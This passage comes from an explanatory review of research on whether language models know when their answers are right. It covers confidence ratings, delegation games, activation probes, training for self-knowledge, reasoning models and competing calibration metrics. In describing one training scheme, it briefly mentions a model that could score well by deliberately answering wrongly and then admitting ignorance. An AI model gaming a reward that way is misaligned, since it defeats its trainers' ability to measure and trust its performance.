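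The weak response to a changed answer is more worrying, and standard metrics can fail to reveal it because a mix of easy and hard questions can produce a good AUROC on its own. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that used only each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it would give the answers "3" and "4" to the same question the same confidence.

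Their sensitivity score measures whether confidence changes between different answers, but not whether it changes in the right direction. It can also penalize a method that is working properly. If the model's two answers to the robe question are "4" and "5", both are wrong, and equally low confidence in each would be appropriate.

### Games instead of self-report

Asking a model for its confidence has a basic weakness because the training text is full of people describing their confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided this problem with a method from animal research, which lets a monkey skip a trial when it is uncertain instead of giving a percentage. Ackerman designed two games on this principle and tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on science questions and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

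The Delegate Game works like this:

1. The model takes an ordinary test, which shows which questions it gets right.
2. A new prompt shows it a record of 50 other questions, including whether a simulated teammate got each one right.
3. For each question in the game, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.
4. Ackerman measures how closely the decisions follow the model's results on the ordinary test, after removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's subject and length.

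Many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 for any model on any question set, where 1 would be perfect. Ackerman also compared the decisions with each model's uncertainty on the ordinary test, measured by how widely it had spread its token probabilities over the options. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. In most cases, the ratings followed visible signs of difficulty more closely, and the models' earlier uncertainty less closely, than the decisions in the game did. So for the same models and questions, a study based on self-report would have found less self-knowledge than a study based on choices. However, the link between decisions and uncertainty could be mechanical, because the answer tokens compete with the token for "delegate". When Ackerman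 had some of the models give only the decision, the link became weaker but generally remained.

The models gained little from their self-knowledge. A team can outscore both of its members if the model delegates the right questions, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, which Ackerman suggests may explain GPT-5's weak result. Several models also misjudged difficulty, delegating more on questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at those.

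The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. Ackerman shows the model a question from the ordinary test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing it the earlier answer. In a control condition, he tells the model only that its response was lost in transmission. If the model changes 20% of its answers in the control condition and 50% in the game, the increase is 30 points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

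Changing an answer doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, because a model that picked at random from four options would change its answer 75% of the time. Ackerman therefore checked whether models did better than chance on questions they had got wrong, whether they tended to switch to the option they had ranked second, and whether they had simply become more uncertain. Of the twelve models he could check this way, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

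Ackerman uses "limited metacognition" to mean that the abilities are weak, appear on some question sets but not others, and seem to differ from the human versions. In the Second Chance Game, for example, models were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of, whereas a person who avoided an earlier answer by predicting it would presumably find this easiest when the answer was obvious to them. "Limited" describes how much self-knowledge the models used in the games, and they may have had more.

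### Ratings that models do not act on

A model may have information about its errors without acting on it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after attempting each problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy both times, but the models' reasoning was not consistently longer or shorter when their confidence was low.

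However, reasoning length is a rough measure of effort. A model can reasonably spend little time on both easy and hopeless problems, so the lack of a simple relation doesn't prove that it ignores its confidence. Cao and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict Ackerman's. Ackerman told models to maximize the team's score and gave them an explicit choice, while Cao and colleagues didn't tell their models to adjust their effort to their ratings.

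To test whether the ratings were useful, Cao and colleagues wrote a program that decided for the model whether to accept an answer or request another attempt. The program followed a rule that they had fitted to Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings on 100 separate problems. A separate step chose among the attempts.

| Method, on 1,859 problems | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
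| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Four attempts, then a combined answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| More attempts when the ratings suggest it | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The program got better results than always making four attempts, at about half the cost. Not all of the gain comes from knowing when to retry, because the model was also given the earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them on each new attempt. Still, this result would be hard to get if the ratings were uninformative.

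Cao and colleagues did not use the ratings to choose among attempts at the same problem, because the ratings often barely differed between attempts and did not reliably identify the best one. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding. Confidence may be a good guide to which problems a model is likely to get wrong, but a much worse guide to which answers to the same problem are right.

### Why stated and internal confidence diverge

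One explanation is that models imitate people. Xiong and colleagues point out that ratings from 80 to 100 in multiples of five resemble how people in the training text express confidence.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for an explanation in the activations of small models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer each question 50 times, then trained one probe to predict the share of correct answers and another to predict the confidence the models stated when asked only for a rating. Both probes worked on new questions, so the activations contained information about both the model's accuracy and the rating it was about to give.

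Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along that direction raises the probe's prediction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. For one Qwen model, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. This suggests that the model computes its confidence rating mostly from something other than its information about accuracy, although perpendicular directions can still give correlated predictions if the activations along them are correlated.

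The prompt also affected how similar the directions were. With a different way of computing the directions, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as -0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may have been enough to change the activations.

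Miao and Ungar then tried to correct the ratings by adding a vector for high or low confidence to the activations, which moved the stated confidence in the expected direction. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition math, average stated confidence ranged from 18% at the strongest downward setting to 86% at the strongest upward one. When they used the accuracy probe to choose the setting for each question, the ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points for a Mistral model and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

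Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to read it out. Their results show that a model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than its ratings do. But the researchers trained the probe on a record of right and wrong answers and passed its estimates back to the model through the added vector, so the results don't show that the model could have used the information without this help.

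### What a null result shows

A null result here means that a model's confidence, obtained by one method, does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. What follows from it depends on the method:

| Method | What a null result shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The chosen tokens do not help to find errors | The model split its probability among several wordings, or post-training distorted it |
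| Stated confidence | Users can't find errors from the ratings this prompt produces | The model falls back on favorite numbers, and another prompt or scale would do better |
| Agreement | Repeating the question does not expose errors | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Choices | The model does not use such information in this game | The model is reluctant to delegate or misjudges its teammate |

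On school math with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, which is close to guessing. With the same prompt, agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.93. A researcher who had only asked for confidence ratings might have reported that GPT-3.5 could not identify its wrong math answers, even though agreement among its answers distinguished right from wrong ones well.

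For someone who sees only the ratings, though, the 0.55 is the result that matters. A student who asks a math assistant how sure it is doesn't benefit from information that appears only when someone asks the question five times.

A null result is more convincing if the same method, with the same prompt, finds self-knowledge in another model, because this shows the method can detect it. It is also more convincing if methods with different weaknesses agree. A model that gives poor confidence ratings, repeats its mistakes consistently and delegates at random probably has little usable information about its errors on the questions tested, though a probe might still find some in its activations.

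## Does the result depend on which model is tested?

The same test can find self-knowledge in one model and almost none in another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park and colleagues asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, claimed to know the answers to 20% of the questions it got right and 19% of those it got wrong, so its claims barely distinguished the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed to know the answers to 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong.

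Park and colleagues combine the two percentages into a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"). The formula is d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*), where *H* is the first percentage, *F* is the second, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A d′ of 0 means the claims carry no information about the answers, and 1 is a moderate value. The percentages in the table are derived from the rates in the paper.

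| Model | Claims to know when right | Claims to know when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

### Do larger models know more about their own answers?

The table suggests that larger models do better, and so do results from the Qwen2.5 family, where d′ rises from 0.20 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.29 at 3 billion and 0.64 at 7 billion. Kadavath and colleagues also found that calibration improved with size, and the review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) suggests that larger models may have better metacognition.

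Self-knowledge does not always improve with model size. Sha and colleagues, in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, compared 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some series, the smallest models were best at this.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that the relationship between capability and self-knowledge differs by developer. They asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to have higher AUROCs, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models had a lower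 AUROC than several GPT and Llama models. A team that tested only Claude models could reasonably have reported that self-knowledge improves with capability, which the Llama results would not have supported.

The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because a developer's larger or newer models usually differ in their training too. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* approaches this problem by weakening models in several ways, such as cutting their reasoning short or storing their weights less precisely. It concludes that the reliability of a model's confidence depends strongly on where its competence comes from. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore differ a lot in how well they judge whether their answers are correct.

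The result also depends on what the model is asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort the task took and several other things from 1 to 10. Confidence was too high in models of every size, whereas effort gave less optimistic predictions that changed little with size. On the easier tasks, the best single rating for each commercial model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale). That figure is probably somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results.

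Very small models often fail because they give almost every answer the same confidence rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time if the prompt just asks for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.554, and it could hardly have been much higher when nearly all the ratings were the same. A probe on the same model's activations reached 0.837. We should therefore expect a negative result for stated confidence in a small model, and such a result is weak evidence about larger models.

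### Base models and assistants

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training affects calibration. On part of the MMLU exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 points after it.

A model can lose calibration in post-training and still have information about which of its answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in an assistant they trained, and they mostly repaired it by raising the temperature. This makes all the probabilities less extreme but adds no information about which answers are wrong, so the assistant's probabilities must still have separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

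A base model is a poor choice for studying stated confidence, since no one has trained it to follow an instruction such as "rate your confidence". Assistants are the natural subjects for those studies, while base models tend to do well in studies of token probabilities, so the comparison between them can go either way depending on the method. But post-training alone doesn't guarantee useful ratings. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) asked ten models, eight of them assistants, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between predicted and real accuracy was 0.04.

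### Models that reason before answering

Studies disagree most about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. These models often consider an alternative, go back or check a step, which might make them better judges of their own answers.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that they are. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The test had 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two sets of factual questions and four sets of difficult exam questions, half of them mathematical. Each model worked out an answer, considered how sure it was and chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.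 Three of the pairs show how the size of the gain varies:

| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Hard math exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.9 → 4.2 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 8.4 → 2.9 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.681 → 0.633 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 13.0 → 10.4 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.590 → 0.645 |

For Qwen2.5, reasoning cut the ECE on trivia by two thirds but hardly changed the AUROC.

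The paper probably contains a copying error, because it reports identical scores to three decimal places on all six sets for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. With one of them left out, the main finding still holds in 27 of 30 comparisons. But the likely error casts doubt on the comparison between Qwen3 with thinking turned on and off, which would otherwise be one of the most informative because the weights are the same.

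Yoon and colleagues also ran experiments that don't depend on those numbers. When they made R1-Distill-Qwen answer trivia questions without any reasoning, its ECE rose from 4.2 to 15.0 points and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.689. When they kept the reasoning but edited out the detours and second thoughts, the ECE was 16.1 and the AUROC was 0.734. Removing only the part where the model considered its confidence made little difference. They showed GLM-4, a non-reasoning model, three examples of this kind of reasoning, and its ECE fell from 15.0 to 2.9. These results are good evidence that exploring alternatives makes stated confidence more accurate, at least on factual questions.

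Sha and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their experiments, long and deterministic reasoning improved the models' answers but made it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Small models that learned to imitate the reasoning of large ones also developed this weakness.

Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning did not help models predict their own success on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems that take many steps to solve. They ran five OpenAI and five Claude configurations on 499 problems, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked the model after every call to estimate its chance of eventual success. The four reasoning configurations (o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were at least about as overconfident as the others, and no better at separating successes from failures. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1's confidence separated successes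 from failures significantly better after it submitted a solution than at the start, but this was not the case with reasoning at the medium setting.

### Do the tasks explain the disagreement?

Differences in what the models were asked explain much of the conflict between Yoon and Barkan. Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence in an answer that the model had just worked out and could reconsider. Barkan and colleagues asked for a forecast, often before the model had written the code that would decide the outcome. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single questions. Confidence before thinking concerns whether the model can solve the problem at all, while confidence after thinking concerns whether its particular answer is right. A model could easily be good at one of these judgments and bad at the other.

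But this can't be the whole explanation, because Barkan and colleagues also asked for a final rating after the model submitted its solution, and the reasoning models had no advantage there either. Software problems may be harder to judge, since a change to a program can look right and still fail a test the model isn't shown. Only this experiment provides evidence about reasoning, because in the experiment with Python tasks, the researchers turned reasoning off so that models couldn't solve the task before making their prediction.

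The type of task only partly explains the conflict between Yoon and Sha. Reasoning models had a higher AUROC in 21 of Yoon and colleagues' 24 comparisons on exam questions, so the benefit wasn't limited to trivia. The only three exceptions were on exam questions, though, and two were in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. Non-reasoning models tended to report 95% confidence if their answer was among the options and 85% if they had to pick the closest one, which Yoon and colleagues call an unearned advantage. That criticism seems too harsh, because failing to find one's answer among the options is a good reason for doubt, and a user would benefit from the lower rating.

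Another possibility is that reasoning fixes the errors that a model can detect. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right without reasoning and is 90% confident in each of those answers. Of its 40 wrong answers, it gives 20 a confidence of 90% and 20 a confidence of 50%. Its AUROC is 0.75. Now suppose that reasoning lets it correct the 20 answers it doubted, so that it gets 80 right and is 90% confident in everything. Its AUROC falls to 0.50, although it noticed the same mistakes as before, while its ECE improves from 22 points to 10. A team using ECE could truthfully report that reasoning improved the model's calibration, while a team using AUROC could truthfully report that the model's confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

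This would fit the results for GLM on math, where calibration improved but discrimination got worse. It would also explain why the benefit is clearer on trivia, where reasoning changes few answers. But it can't explain all the results, because most reasoning models in the Yoon study improved on both measures.

The kind of reasoning probably matters too. Sha and colleagues use the word "deterministic" in their conclusion, which suggests reasoning that moves toward a single answer, while Yoon and colleagues found that considering alternatives improved calibration the most. This only partly reconciles the two results, because even the edited, straightforward reasoning in Yoon and colleagues' experiment gave a higher AUROC than no reasoning.

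### More thinking and more doubt

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Making a model that already reasons think longer seems to help less. When they added "Wait" to the end of the reasoning to make models continue, calibration did not reliably improve.

Other studies have found that calibration gets worse with more reasoning. Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, raised the reasoning setting from low to high and saw the ECE rise by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. On questions that models got wrong at every setting, confidence in the wrong answers also grew with more reasoning. That finding is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that became more confident about *everything* would show the same pattern. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning makes small models overconfident on problems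 designed to mislead, and limits its claim to such conditions. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that larger reasoning budgets worsened calibration, but their models had to judge how confident *experts* were in statements about climate and health, which mostly tests knowledge of science.

The method of measuring confidence can even reverse the effect of reasoning on calibration. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning always improved the calibration of agreement among repeated answers, but it usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities. This is probably because once a model has written out its conclusion, the final answer is almost certain to repeat it, so the token probability is close to 100% whether or not the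 conclusion is right.

Reasoning also has mixed effects on whether a model declines to answer:

- Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that reasoning models say "I don't know" less often on factual questions.
- *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking reduced false answers in most models but increased them in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without thinking, Gemini had declined more than 58% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.
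- *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos that did not contain the answer. Thinking raised the rate of correct refusals by 4 to 13 percentage points in one model and lowered it in a Qwen model, which sometimes expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave a confident answer anyway.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. It found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgments often had no relation to whether the answer was right. A researcher who counts phrases like "I'm not sure" may therefore find more apparent self-knowledge in reasoning models even if they are no better at spotting their errors.

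### Teaching a model to judge its answers

If a model fails a test of self-knowledge, researchers can try training it to pass. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues found that prompting alone was not enough to produce good confidence estimates, but fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers was.

Such training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Cacioli preregistered an attempt on Gemma 3 4B, filing the plan publicly before collecting the results. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

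The plan had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model learned to write "95%". Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not planned, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model that received the same confidence values in random order scored 0.501. The successful model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so the ratings were useful but far too extreme. Someone would need to repeat the experiment before relying on the positive result, because Cacioli chose the change after seeing what had gone wrong. The negative result is sound, but it came from a flawed training set and doesn't show that Gemma can't learn the skill.

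Park and colleagues used a different kind of training:

1. They make many copies of a model and change each copy's weights slightly at random.
2. Each copy answers trivia questions and says, in a separate conversation, whether it knows each answer.
3. A copy gets 2 points for a right answer that it claims to know, 1 point for any answer it says it doesn't know, and 0 for a wrong answer that it claims to know.
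4. They move the original model's weights toward the changes that scored well, and repeat.

The extra point for right answers keeps the model from scoring well by deliberately answering wrongly and then correctly reporting that it doesn't know. After training, the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than that of any commercial model in the table. The other four models reached 0.89 to 0.94. The gains carried over to other datasets and languages, and to invented facts that the researchers had just taught a model. This makes it unlikely that the models had only learned which trivia topics are easy.

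An ability gained through fine-tuning doesn't show whether users can trust the assistant they have, because fine-tuning produces a different model. The trained Qwen succeeded, but the original model's d′ is still 0.29.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that a model already has a signal of its uncertainty before it is trained to express it, and that the training only improves how the model puts that signal into words. But training on thousands of labeled examples can also teach a model which questions it tends to get wrong, so testing the model before this training gives better evidence about whether it had the information all along.

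Yax and colleagues fine-tuned their ten models to predict their own accuracy, which raised the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics absent from training. For one Qwen model trained on medical questions, though, the predictions correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). If the model put nearly all its probability on one wrong option, the trained version usually predicted success. On arithmetic, where the new topics were much like the training topics, the predictions correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99).

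The models apparently learned early in training to use how strongly they already favored one answer. They learned to recognize their confident mistakes only later, and only on questions similar to the training examples. Those mistakes matter most in safety work, so a good score on questions close to the training data could be dangerously reassuring. The fine-tuned models could also no longer answer the questions themselves. Yax and colleagues arguably built a separate predictor out of the model, and it is a stretch to say that the original model knows what the predictor knows.

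### What newer models change

The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overturn at least one older conclusion. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63 for stated confidence, and many readers concluded from this that asking a model how sure it is was almost useless. A d′ of 0.94 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. Trivia is easier to judge than some of Xiong and colleagues' tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it is no longer reasonable to say that commercial models' stated confidence fails to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

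The older finding of overconfidence has held up much better. GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answer to 77% of the trivia questions it got wrong. Barkan and colleagues found that every GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 configuration they tested overestimated its chances of solving software problems.

High accuracy can hide poor self-knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash was right about whether it knew the answer 90.7% of the time, but it answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by claiming to know every answer. The same strategy would have raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As models answer more questions correctly, the share of correct self-assessments will rise even if the models get no better at recognizing their errors.

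All three models have successors, and the differences between models described here are large enough that the newer ones may behave differently.

### Models that nobody can test again

Anyone can download Gemma 3 4B's weights and repeat Cacioli's experiment, but researchers can query a closed model only through its developer's servers. If the developer updates the model without changing its name, a second team may get a different result without knowing why. If the developer withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Outside researchers have never been able to repeat Kadavath and colleagues' study on the same models, because Anthropic never released them.

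Naming the exact version of a model lets others tell whether they are testing the same one. Barkan and colleagues, for example, specify the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. But others can only repeat the test on that version while the developer still offers it. Testing a successor doesn't directly check the original finding, since a better result could mean either that the finding was wrong or that the model has improved.

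If a study saves the model's replies, other researchers can regrade them or calculate a different metric years later. But once the model is withdrawn, they can't find out whether it would have done better with another prompt or more time to reason, which is often what the disagreement is about.

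## Can the same data support opposite conclusions?

Two teams can analyze the same saved answers and confidence ratings and still disagree about whether a model knows when it is right. They may use different metrics, or different scorers and so disagree about which answers were right. One study published in 2026 ran into both problems.

### Two models and a hundred questions

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Model B gives each right answer 95% and each wrong answer 70%.

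On expected calibration error (ECE), A wins. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers with similar confidence and weighting each group's gap by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, and Σ is the sum over the groups. All of A's answers are in one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. B has 80 answers with 95% confidence and 100% accuracy, and 20 answers with 70% confidence and 0% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18.

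On AUROC, B wins. AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(the right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two are tied)

A's answers are always tied, which gives 0.5. B's right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones, which gives a perfect 1.

With *p* for the confidence and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score is

Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

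Lower is better. A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and B scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.10. B wins here too, despite its worse calibration, because the Brier score combines three things:

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is calculated like ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between the confidence groups. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and it is 0.16 for both models. A's score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and B's is 0.10 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.10. Miscalibration worsens B's score by 0.10, but telling its right and wrong answers apart improves it by 0.16. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell which part made the difference.

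Normalized metacognitive information is a newer measure, based on information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

normalized metacognitive information = (*H* − *H*′) / *H*

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the model's confidence is known. If a share *q* of the answers is right, *H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), which is 0.72 bits for both models. *H*′ is the average uncertainty left within the confidence groups. A's confidence never varies, so it removes none of the uncertainty, while B's removes all of it. The score doesn't depend on whether the higher confidence goes to right or wrong answers, so a model that gave 70% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones would also score 1, although its AUROC would be 0.

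| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 | A |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.10 | B |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Normalized metacognitive information | 0 | 1 | B |

For most purposes, B is more useful. A user who double-checks every answer rated below 80% will catch all of B's mistakes, and a developer with some graded answers could correct B's ratings by replacing 95% with 100% and 70% with 0%. A's ratings can't be corrected this way because they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without that correction, though, a user who takes B's 70% ratings at face value will accept answers that are always wrong, so B's high ECE reflects a real problem.

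ECE also depends on how the researchers group the answers. If they put all answers with 50% to 100% confidence in one group, B has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, so its ECE drops from 0.18 to 0.10 on the same data.

Real models can come close to A. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) analyzed data from 20 models that had to decide after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, and the correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right was −0.001. Cacioli argues that researchers should check whether a model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones before they interpret it further.

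### Allowing for how hard the task is

AUROC has its own weakness, because it tends to be higher when the model is better at the task. Suppose a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. If most of the sentences are clear, its few mistakes will mostly be on borderline ones, where its confidence should be lower. If nearly all of them are ambiguous, its confidence will be similar for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC will be lower even if it uses the available evidence just as well.

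Psychologists deal with this by first measuring how well the model does the task, using d′. Park and colleagues applied d′ to models' claims to know an answer, but here it applies to the answers themselves. It compares how often the model calls positive sentences positive with how often it calls negative sentences positive. If these rates are 90% and 10%, d′ is about 2.6.

The measure comes from signal detection theory, which treats each sentence as giving the model some amount of evidence. The evidence follows one bell curve for positive sentences and another for negative ones, and d′ is the distance between their centers. An ideal observer would base its confidence on all of this evidence, so the theory predicts from d′ how well that observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones.

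Meta-d′ reverses the calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. It has no simple formula, so researchers use a computer to search for the value that makes the observed ratings most likely. They then calculate

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

This ratio is the "metacognitive efficiency" that Dai and Wang used to compare rating scales. A value of 1 means the ratings lose none of the information behind the answers. The value can exceed 1 if the model gathers more information between answering and rating.

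The correction can reverse a comparison. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models 20,000 short texts to classify as positive or negative, 10,000 sentences to classify as spoken or written, and 10,000 sentences from which they might have deleted a "the". After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. These are five of their nine results:

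| Model and task | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, spoken or written | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Medium, spoken or written | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

By AUROC, GPT-5 was much better at judging its answers about positive and negative texts than its answers about spoken and written ones. By M-ratio, it was about equally good at both, and the first task was just easier for it. The two measures rank the models in the last two rows in opposite orders, with DeepSeek higher on AUROC and Mistral higher on M-ratio.

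Servajean and Servajean chose that last pair to illustrate the problem, and it differs in both model and task. When they compared different models on the same task, the two metrics mostly agreed. The conflict is therefore mainly a risk for claims that a model knows itself better in one area than in another.

The right metric depends on what someone wants to know. A user who relies on the ratings to catch mistakes should care about AUROC, because the user doesn't need to know why the ratings work. A researcher who wants to know whether a model makes good use of the information it has needs something like the M-ratio. But the M-ratio relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and psychologists have recently questioned whether it is fully independent of d′. It was also designed for tasks with two possible answers, unlike most questions people ask a chatbot.

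### A result that changed twice

In March 2026, Cacioli posted a study that applied the M-ratio to open questions. By July the study was in its third version and its main conclusions had changed twice, although it still used 224,000 answers from the same four models.

The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters: the base and assistant versions of Llama 3, a Mistral assistant and a Gemma 2 assistant. Each answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions that people had typed into Google, at seven temperatures. Cacioli took the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. A program marked an answer right if it was at least 85% similar to an accepted answer.

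In the first version, Mistral had the highest d′ (1.60) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85), while Gemma had the lowest d′ (0.95) and an M-ratio of 1.05. Cacioli reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders and recommended the M-ratio to developers who want a system to act on its confidence.

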